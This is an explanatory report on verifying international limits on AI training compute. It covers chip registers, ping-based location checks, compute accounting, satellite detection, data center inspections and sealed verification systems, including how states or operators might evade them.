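AI's civilian uses are a weaker objection to the nuclear comparison than they first seem, because IAEA inspectors also routinely check technology that has civilian uses. The machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Inspectors can distinguish the two uses by the enrichment level. The reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, while a weapon needs about 90 percent. But a chip used for a month to train a forbidden model looks just like one used to forecast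 the weather. Nuclear inspection is therefore a good model for finding and counting AI hardware, but a poor one for learning how it was used.

### The six questions answered

| Question | IAEA safeguards | Resident inspectors under the 1987 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | The staff of an international agency | About thirty people sent by the rival government |
| What do they see? | Accounts, nuclear material, buildings and camera records; under the Additional Protocol, also places without nuclear material | The trucks leaving a factory and any missiles on them, but not the workshops |
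| Where? | Inside the state's facilities, with further analysis in Vienna | At the factory gate |
| With whose consent? | The state agrees in advance to whole classes of visits but can still bar the door; nuclear-weapon states choose what to open | Both governments agreed in the treaty, and each had inspectors in the other's country |
| How often? | Cameras run all the time; visits range from monthly checks of the most dangerous material to almost none | Every day for thirteen years |
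| What follows a bad finding? | A report to the Board, which can go to the Security Council; any penalty depends on governments | A dispute between the two governments, and at worst the end of the treaty |

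## Compute accounting

Counting a country's AI chips shows how much computing it could have done, but a cap on training compute limits what it actually does. Baker and colleagues split their two tasks, checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones, into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

- the declared training runs and other jobs happened as described;
- those jobs obey the rule;
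- the declared clusters, or groups of linked chips, did no other large job on the side;
- no large cluster exists that its owner failed to declare.

A state that passes all four checks can't have committed a large violation. A state that wants to cheat needs to beat only one, and would choose the weakest. It could also cheat a little on two and combine the results, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each check than for the rule as a whole, perhaps half.

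*Compute accounting* is the method for detecting undeclared computing jobs. Inspectors add up the declared uses of a group of chips and compare the total with what the chips could have done, much as the IAEA balances a fuel factory's plutonium. Chips are easier to account for than electricity, which every industry uses, or software, which takes up almost no space. The comparison is of little use without a reliable list of the chips, so the first step is to set up a register.

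### A register from the factory to the scrapyard

Only a few plants can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Inspectors at such plants could count the chips going out, and each chip would carry an identification number that is hard to forge. A register would then list the firm that built the chip into a server, the data center that received it and every later owner. It would also have to record when the chip is destroyed, since an owner could otherwise report a working chip as broken and move it elsewhere. Because chips differ in speed, the register could state each owner's total in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power.

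The chip count has to start at the factory because buyers can lie about who they are. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A register based on buyers' reports would have listed the front companies as ordinary customers. With a factory count, inspectors would at least know how many chips they had to find.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose an operator has declared 50,000 chips in a data center and secretly moved 2,500 of them. Each randomly picked chip has a 95 percent chance of being in place, so the chance that all 60 chips in a sample are there is 0.95^60, or just under 5 percent. If only 500 chips are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance of catching the removal. Baker and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for the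 whole life of a chip, with an exemption for owners of small quantities.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to cover. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023. Inspectors would have to trace most of the older chips through sales records and visits, and a hidden site could use any they missed.

### Confirming where a chip is

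Inspectors can confirm a chip's location by going to see it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would count the chips in a data center and set up cameras to show whether any are removed. Governments could start this immediately, but it requires letting foreign inspectors into the data center.

The less intrusive option is a timed signal, or *ping*. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, so a fast reply is good evidence that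 the key is nearby.

Ping replies are weaker evidence of where the chip is than of where its key is. If the owner extracts the key, an ordinary computer at the declared address can answer the pings while the chip works somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem with remote checks.

Engineers have demonstrated ping-based location verification on H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still there, but not which building in a large city houses it. Inspectors need to know the building for compute accounting, because they have to match each chip to the cluster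 whose work they are adding up. Pings also can't reach data centers that their owners have cut off from the internet for security, which probably include many military ones.

### American law on chip locations

The United States doesn't yet have a law that requires location checks on AI chips, but Congress is close to passing one. Under the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, the Commerce Department would have to ensure that exported AI chips are tracked, either by following their location or by checking inventories. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text by 4 December.

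A House committee approved an earlier version of the Chip Security Act in March. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blogger's reading of that version, notes that Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose the method. One option is "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that the word doesn't require random timing, so an owner who knows the date could arrange for the chips to be there. This is a good objection, and Commerce could meet it with short-notice visits like the IAEA's.

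Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would give hackers a new way to attack the chips. This would be a greater worry under a treaty, because a rival government would want a say in the design.

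Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delay (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia will also send inspectors (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). It has not said when the software requirement will start.

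All of this serves American export controls. The act tracks chips that leave the United States, mainly to keep them out of China. A register for a frontier limit would also have to cover chips that stay in America and those that Chinese companies make for themselves. China would be very unlikely to accept software from an American company that American officials can use for audits. The Nvidia program could show whether operators will tolerate tracking and how often the tracking is wrong.

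### Adding up the chip-hours

With a reliable list of chips, inspectors can start on the work the chips did. They need to know how many hours the chips were active, and an electricity meter on the power supply to each server can show that. The operator supplies a log of jobs, with the number of operations in each. Inspectors then have to confirm that the logged jobs are real, for instance by re-running random pieces of them. Finally they convert the confirmed operations into the chip-hours the jobs should have needed:

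chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work.

A data center that runs 50,000 H100s for 90 days uses 108 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 40 percent of its top speed, the data center does about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the operator declares one training run of 1.48 × 10^26 FLOP, that run accounts for about 103 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, or 95 percent of the total. The other 5 percent equals 2,500 chips working for the whole 90 days, which could have done about 8 × 10^24 FLOP of other computation.

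A gap in the compute accounts may well have an innocent cause, such as failed chips, runs that crashed and restarted, or engineers trying things out. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors start by asking for an explanation, then investigate a narrow question, and only then demand more access or a temporary pause.

The utilization figure is a more serious difficulty because it can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. Suppose the operator's engineers have raised it to 44 percent while inspectors still assume 40. The declared run then takes only 93 million chip-hours, and the operator can hide 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times what inspectors would calculate from the accounts. Inspectors could guard against this by assuming 50 percent, but then an honest operator stuck at 40 would seem to have 24 percent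 of its chip-hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors could help such an operator become more efficient, but acknowledge that this would mean transferring technology, possibly to a rival.

Better measurements would reduce the uncertainty. Inspectors can estimate the computation used by multiplying the chips' energy use by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. This rate varies with temperature, clock speed and the type of calculation. The training speed of Meta's Llama 3, for example, varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Chips also repeat some calculations because that can be faster than fetching stored results, so energy readings include work that doesn't count toward the size of the run.

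Another method compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job produces on a reference machine. It might expose an operator who has found a more efficient way to run the job, because that would probably change the pattern. Researchers don't yet know how hard it would be to fake the pattern while using fewer chip-hours.

Electricity meters for a whole building are cheap and standard, but inspectors must subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Measuring each chip is more precise, but it may require changes to server design and would take millions of devices across the industry. In either case, inspectors would need to walk through the building looking for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

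### Thresholds and the size of the gap

Whether a gap of 5 percent matters depends on the threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that treaty proposals set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 for its strictest duties, and a since-revoked US executive order required reports above 10^26. The table applies these figures to the 50,000 chips in the example.

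| Threshold (FLOP) | Time for the unexplained 5 percent to reach it | Unexplained share that would reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | About 3 years | 64 percent |
| 10^25 | About 4 months | 6.4 percent |
| 10^24 | 12 days | 0.64 percent |
| 10^23 | 28 hours | 0.06 percent |
| 10^21 | 17 minutes | 0.0006 percent |

Rough accounts are good enough at this site to enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP. They are barely adequate at 10^25, and below that the hidden run can't be distinguished from measurement error. Even a thousand H100s running for two months at the speed in the example, about the smallest use that Baker and colleagues set out to check, perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so most of the proposed treaty thresholds are too low to enforce with these accounts.

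Errors also accumulate across sites. Twenty data centers like this one, each with 5 percent unexplained, would leave room for a hidden run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if their spare chips could work together. Scher and Thiergart expect such distributed training to become easier. The IAEA has the same problem with accumulated errors at large fuel factories.

Governments could avoid some of this arithmetic by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that communicate quickly with one another but exchange very little data with the outside. Such a group can still answer users' questions in text, but it can't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to see and monitor the cables but wouldn't need to read any code. The restriction suits data centers that only serve finished models. An operator that switched its chips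 between serving and training would lose much of that flexibility.

### What works now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how ready they are. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, since they already list which chips a customer rented and for how long. They don't cover organizations that own their data centers, including the largest developers and many armed forces. Power monitoring is also ready for detecting large clusters in operation, but it can't by itself distinguish training a model from simulating the climate, and no published study gives its false alarm rate.

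Software that classifies computing jobs from power use, network traffic and similar signs has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Ansari expects that making such software withstand deliberate evasion, and checking the identities of cloud customers, will require engineering but no new science.

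A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts its operations would help accounting most, but it is among the least ready mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years before enough chips have it. If work had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, enough chips would have the meter in late 2031 at the earliest. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's control software. Replacing chips would also be expensive, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of 4 million new H100s at $120 billion.

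In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a separate secure processor attached to each existing chip. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. About 17 months later, Ansari still placed this kind of device among ideas without a working prototype.

Governments that wanted compute accounting next year would therefore have to rely on meters, logs, cameras and visits. These methods might catch a state that secretly used a third of a declared cluster, but probably not one that hid 3 percent. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Physical access is more intrusive, however, because inspectors would have to learn in person what a sealed device could one day confirm.

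### What the accounts reveal

The register is the less sensitive part because it shows who owns chips and where they are, which a competitor can't use to build a better model. But it could help an attacker choose targets. Iran raised the same fear about its uranium. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states can protect data centers through deterrence and physical shielding. This argument is persuasive for two nuclear powers but much less so for a small country whose few data centers a stronger neighbor could destroy.

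Records of use are much more revealing. The utilization figure alone shows how good a company's engineers are, and a sudden change in power use can indicate when a new model began training. Inspectors may need the company's code, training data and model to confirm the declared operations. If the cluster also serves the public, the records include what customers typed, which may include medical questions or a law firm's documents.

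Operators can reduce this exposure by storing less. They could keep customers' data for only a few days, or let large customers store their own and produce it on request. They could also give inspectors a *hash* of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and operators would have to preserve only the corresponding records. Operators couldn't predict which records inspectors would choose, so they would risk getting caught if they falsified any of them.

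In a sealed analysis, inspectors could bring computers they trust into a room the operator controls. The computers would analyze the company's records, and the operator would check that only a short result left the room, such as whether the declared jobs explain the chip-hours. Both sides would have to examine the equipment first. Meters would need the same scrutiny because they could conceal spying devices. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple meter designs that both sides agree on and having inspectors read the data on site under supervision.

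Military users are the hardest case. A defense ministry could have its jobs checked in the sealed room, but it might not trust that the room is really sealed, and it might not want a rival to know even how much computing it uses. If the parties exempted military work, as the European convention on AI exempts national defense, the exemption could become the largest gap in the accounts. If a ministry used 20 percent of the cluster in the example, the exemption would leave four times as much computing unexplained as the 5 percent gap.

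| Question | Chip register and location checks | Accounts of a data center's work |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | Inspectors at factories and data centers, or whoever runs the servers that send the pings | Technicians from a rival government or an agency, or computers that both sides have examined |
| What do they see? | Who owns which chips, and where they are | Meter readings and job logs; without sealed analysis, also code, models and customers' data |
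| Where? | At the factory and in the data center, or from abroad by ping | Inside the data center |
| With whose consent? | Under a treaty, the state agrees in advance; Nvidia already imposes terms on some foreign buyers | The state agrees in advance and must make its companies cooperate; its armed forces may want an exemption |
| How often? | Random visits, and pings at any time | Meters run all the time, and inspectors compare the totals every few months |
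| What follows a bad finding? | A search for the missing chips | A request for an explanation, then closer inspection and perhaps a pause |

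## Access to data centers

Until engineers build devices that can confirm compute accounts remotely, inspectors have to visit data centers. Scher and Thiergart find that physical access can stand in for missing technology if governments have enough political will to allow it. In November 2024 they thought secure location checks inside the chips were at least two years away, while inspectors could start visiting almost at once. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version from their research institute, adds that such visits would need a tighter and more detailed agreement. Ansari also rates inspection as usable today, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

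*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to sort verification methods by what the inspected state has to allow. A government can use five of the paper's ten methods without anyone's permission, including satellites and customs records. Three require the state to let inspectors in, and two depend on international rules about how companies design chips. The options below range from no access to a permanent presence.

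### Looking from outside

Large AI data centers are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that stand out in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The group's researchers combine the images with building permits and company documents, without entering the sites. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covered 75 sites by August. For one of them, in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates 237 megawatts of power for computing, the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. It also estimates which chip models Google has installed there.

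But the Omaha entry marks the site's likely user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI conceding that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much they use, which is what a compute cap limits.

Smaller sites are also harder to detect remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A site of that size fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but needs a cooling plant normally used for a much larger one, so it stands out from above. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the whole facility fits in a shipping container.

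The figure of 10,000 is based on a single study, Joshua Clymer's test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses are too few to establish the minimum detectable size. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may already have better methods than those in published research.

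Even if the figure is right, cheating would still be possible under a low cap. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^26 in about nine and a half months. Those estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

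Other records can narrow the search. Unlike offices and shops, data centers use electricity at a nearly constant rate day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Customs records might show a country importing far more AI chips than its declared sites could use, although they reveal little about chips made domestically. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, which is still far more than a violator would need.

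*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that governments could share electricity data more easily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. It also raises the possibility of inspecting every aluminum smelter, since smelters use about as much power as a large data center and could house one. A search for hidden AI sites could therefore extend to factories that have nothing to do with AI, whose owners would not benefit from the treaty's bargain over computing.

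For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would not rely mainly on searching for secret sites. They think searching may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they would rather track chips from the factory, so that none are available to fill a hidden site.

### Routine visits

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a data center visit. They wrote for American officials who want to check whether exported chips are still where the buyer said, but a treaty inspector would start by checking the same thing. The operator first sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will act as guides. On site, inspectors pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the list, and take photographs stamped with the time and place. They then report any discrepancies and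 the operator's explanations.

Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but invasive. As an example of a failure, they cite a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that were already gone. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run, examine the labels for tampering, and confirm the identity of their guides.

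Besides counting chips, inspectors for a frontier limit would need to check the building and its cabling. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the building with its design, as the IAEA does, ideally during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. The cabling matters because the connections between chips determine whether they can work together on one large training run. Inspectors could also leave numbered seals, power meters and cameras pointed at the racks, and look for signs of tampering when they returned.

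Inspectors should return at random times. If visits average one a month and the operator can't predict them, a 90-day violation has about a 5 percent chance of falling between two visits. If visits average one every three months, the chance rises to 37 percent. Regular quarterly visits would be worse still, because the operator could plan around the dates.

Frequent visits need many inspectors. If five people spent three days a month at each of the 75 sites on Epoch AI's list, that would take 13,500 person-days a year, almost as many as IAEA teams spent in the field in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Many of those contain no AI chips, but someone might have to confirm that.

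Some substitutes for in-person visits require less travel. In a video walkthrough, an operator's employee carries a camera through the building while a distant auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate convincing fake video. They give a high rating to a method in which the inspecting government names a few serial numbers and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy. The disruption would be small, since data centers already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips that researchers studied, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. The inspecting government would learn that the chips were in the country but nothing about the building they came from.

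### Visits on suspicion and permanent presence

Routine visits cover declared sites. If satellite images or an informant pointed to an undeclared site, the parties would need a right to demand access at short notice. Wasil and colleagues model this right on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which have never been used. An accusation can expose the source behind it, and a mistaken one embarrasses the accuser.

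*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international search warrants for properties, files and computers as a possible remedy. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. Requiring a judge's approval would protect a state from harassment better than relying on a rival's word, and would make a refusal harder to excuse. But few governments let a foreign judge authorize searches of their territory, so they may find the warrants harder to accept than the visits.

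The parties could instead keep inspectors on site all the time. Scher and Thiergart suggest joint monitoring of fences and gates, as in the missile treaties, and think existing data center security would probably suffice if both sides could watch it. They would also move AI chips into fewer buildings, so that inspectors had fewer entrances to guard. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter system, in which inspectors have continuing access to every covered AI chip and can have a building's power cut as a last resort. They consider it technically sufficient to prevent violations at known sites, but their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles.

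### When visits could verify the rules

A resident inspector can see that 50,000 chips are running but can't tell by looking whether they are training a forbidden model. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today. They think verification could become possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Their plan requires special-purpose devices in the data centers and a neutral facility that the parties build and guard together. Computers at the facility would test records of the work without showing the records to either side.

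They reached this judgment under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- developers can spread a training run over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve;
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work;
- a treaty may have to cover even that secret work.

Assuming the worst makes the conclusion more robust, since a real agreement might face easier conditions. But that assumption doesn't cover politics. Harack and colleagues say that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will, and the few years they describe begin only when governments start making the effort.

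Their view is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's, because access can replace technology most easily when inspectors are checking physical objects. They can count chips and check cables without reading any code. But proving what an unrestricted cluster computed would require either the new equipment or a degree of access to code and models that few governments would grant.

### Why the visits are sensitive

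The most valuable thing in a frontier data center is the trained model, a file that would give anyone who copied it the result of very expensive development for almost nothing. Scher and Thiergart compare how secret model code would be, in some futures where countries need verification, to how secret the locations of nuclear weapons are. The layout of the machines can also be valuable because it may show a competitor how a company cools and links its chips.

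Many data centers also hold their customers' work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Japan could consent to American inspectors visiting that provider, but the visit would put a Chinese company's secrets at risk. An agreement would need to settle whether the customer or its government had any say in such visits.

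Inspections are harder to arrange where data centers may do military work. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that 88 of the 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers had documented ties to the army, the defense industry or bodies under American sanctions. Strider sells such intelligence, and a tie to the army doesn't prove that a building does military work. Still, the overlap would give Beijing a reason to refuse visits, and Washington could object for the same reason because American cloud companies serve the Pentagon. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, so that inspections remain possible later. This would cost little at new sites but much more at sites that already combine them.

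### A sample visit under managed access

The IAEA's managed access could be adapted to data centers. Suppose a treaty forbids undeclared training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and an agency's team wants to visit a data center with 50,000 H100s.

The inspectors announce their visit a day ahead. This gives the operator time to switch off screens, cover labels that name customers and hang sheets over secret equipment, but not to bring back thousands of missing chips without the cameras at the gate recording them. The inspectors hand over their phones at the entrance and use a camera that both sides have examined.

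Inside, the inspectors draw 60 serial numbers from the operator's list, and a guide takes them to each machine by an agreed route. They check each chip's label and have the chip sign a random number with its secret key, which a dummy couldn't do. At five minutes a chip, this takes five hours. As with the sampling of registered chips, checking 60 makes it hard to hide the loss of one chip in 20. Others on the team compare the rooms with the building plans and examine the seals from the last visit.

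The defense ministry rents a locked cage that the host refuses to open. The inspectors walk around it, confirm that no high-speed cable connects it to the rest of the hall, and read a meter on its power supply. If the cage draws one megawatt, it holds about 1,000 H100s, which would need more than nine months to reach the limit of 10^25 FLOP. The inspectors can therefore show that visiting every few months is enough to catch a violation, without learning what the ministry is doing. Newer chips do more computation with the same power, so the inspectors would have to know the chip model or assume the most efficient one available. A ten-megawatt cage could reach the limit in a month, so they would have to insist on more access or report that they could not rule out a violation.

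Before the team leaves, both sides go through the photographs and remove any that show more than the treaty allows. The visit confirms the number of chips and the boundaries of the cage, but the team still has to rely on the accounts to learn what the other chips computed.

### The inspector as spy

Governments could object that every inspector is a potential spy, however carefully the host covers its equipment. An expert who can recognize a disguised training cluster can also recognize a clever design, and will remember it. Inspectors could also plant a device or damage equipment. The fear has some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

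One way to reduce the risk of theft is to choose inspectors with less reason to steal. Baker and colleagues think states would trust a third party more easily than a rival's officials, but such a body might take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence-gathering. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a rival can recruit a neutral inspector. Reciprocity helped make the missile-factory inspectors tolerable, but it works only between countries that both have something worth inspecting.

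Defenders of inspection can also point out that rivals already spy on AI companies. A host knows an inspector's name, chooses the route and can search the bags, but has no such control over a hacker or a bribed employee. Copying a model also requires a connection to the machines, so an inspector cannot do it just by looking at a rack. These arguments are strong for a brief visit to count chips, but weaker for inspectors who stay for years or need to examine code.

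A sheet that the host puts over a machine to protect a secret could also hide a violation. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and look to devices and the neutral facility to ease it. Until those exist, the parties would have to bargain over each sheet, and a state that wanted to cheat would make the same arguments as one that was honestly worried about theft.

### The six questions answered

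| Question | Remote detection | Routine visit | Visit on suspicion | Permanent presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | Governments, and researchers with satellite images | An agency's staff or a rival's officials | The same people, perhaps with a judge's approval | Resident inspectors, helped by cameras |
| What do they see? | Buildings, cooling, power supply and chip imports | Chips, plans, cables and seals, with secrets covered | Whether a building holds undeclared chips | Whatever enters or leaves, and changes to the machines |
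| Where? | From orbit or a desk abroad | Inside declared data centers | At any suspect site, possibly an ordinary factory | At the gate and among the racks |
| With whose consent? | Nobody's, except for some electricity records | The state agrees in advance; customers may object | The state agrees in advance but can still bar the door | The state agrees in advance and hosts the inspectors |
| How often? | As often as satellites pass | At random, perhaps monthly | Rarely | All the time |
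| What follows a bad finding? | Questions, or a request to visit | An explanation, then a closer look | A dispute between governments | An immediate challenge, and in the strictest proposals a shutdown |

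## Oversight of training runs and research

Outsiders need evidence about the computation to learn whether a data center's chips trained a forbidden model. Verifying limits on research would also require them to examine source code, laboratories and scientists' day-to-day work.

A rule has to become a specific claim before anyone can check it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article from a firm that builds verification tools, gives two examples. An operator might claim that its chips are serving a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Some tools can check only one kind of claim, so the firm wants governments to say early which claims matter most.

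*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three complementary ways to check such claims, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, oversight means that people with access read records, ask questions and test models. A proof would let outsiders confirm a result mathematically without seeing the secrets behind it, and infrastructure would be equipment in the data center that records what the chips do. The researchers caution that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and industry.

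### One proposed system, step by step

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published to attract criticism, describes verification infrastructure that two rival governments could use. It assumes that the inspected government and all its companies may be colluding to cheat, and that the inspecting government may be trying to steal models and code. So neither side trusts a chip that the other supplied.

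The system can be followed through a single question that a customer sends to a chatbot:

1. The question enters a group of AI servers through a cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, captures both along with everything else that passes.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a tamper-revealing hash and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A glass splitter in the fiber gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else went out.
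3. The operator keeps the original data and a list of what each batch contained.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. Their request travels over a one-way link, so no secrets can come back along it.
5. The operator feeds that data into a sealed room on its own premises. At least three sets of computers work there separately. The operator trusts one set, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last.
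6. Each set checks that the data match the hashes and repeats the calculation to see whether the declared model really gives that answer. It then applies the treaty's rules, for example by checking whether the model is on an approved list.
7. If the sets agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it. When all is well, it contains only the hashes the inspectors chose.

An operator that can't produce matching data has failed the check. A recalculation that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied or a chip may have malfunctioned. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to find out which happened. If they treated every mismatch as a violation, false alarms would soon wreck the treaty, but if they excused every mismatch, a cheater could blame technical faults.

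The system can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. Deterrence works well against a state that would have to cheat many times, since it would have to stay hidden every time, but less well against a state that expects one short violation to give it a decisive lead.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for the sealed room. Researchers built a system called CIVET that used simple, inspectable equipment to analyze detector readings from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether it had passed. But checking AI work takes far more complex computers, which are harder to trust.

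### The cost of fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for such a tap. The tap is designed for a data center that answers customers' requests, and it sits between the center and the outside world. It wouldn't stop a secret computation inside the building, but it should make it hard to get the results out.

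They estimated costs for 100,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second. A year's outgoing traffic would fill about 1,260 petabytes, and the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data center. Inspectors would need about 200 petabytes to store their hashes. Both figures are deliberately high because they assume a separate hash for every token, and grouping tokens sensibly could reduce them by orders of magnitude. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, inspectors who check 3,200 random records have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record, however large the archive is.

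The tap also has to block hidden messages. An operator could signal to someone outside through the timing of its data packets or through unimportant numbers in their headers. The tap therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those numbers with random ones that both sides generate together. Inspectors could also cheat if a hash covered only one token, because they could identify that token by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time.

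Nobody has built the full device yet. The team's software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 2,500 times slower than the 100-gigabit links common at the edge of data centers. Commercial equipment already copies traffic at 100-gigabit speeds for stock exchanges, and the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

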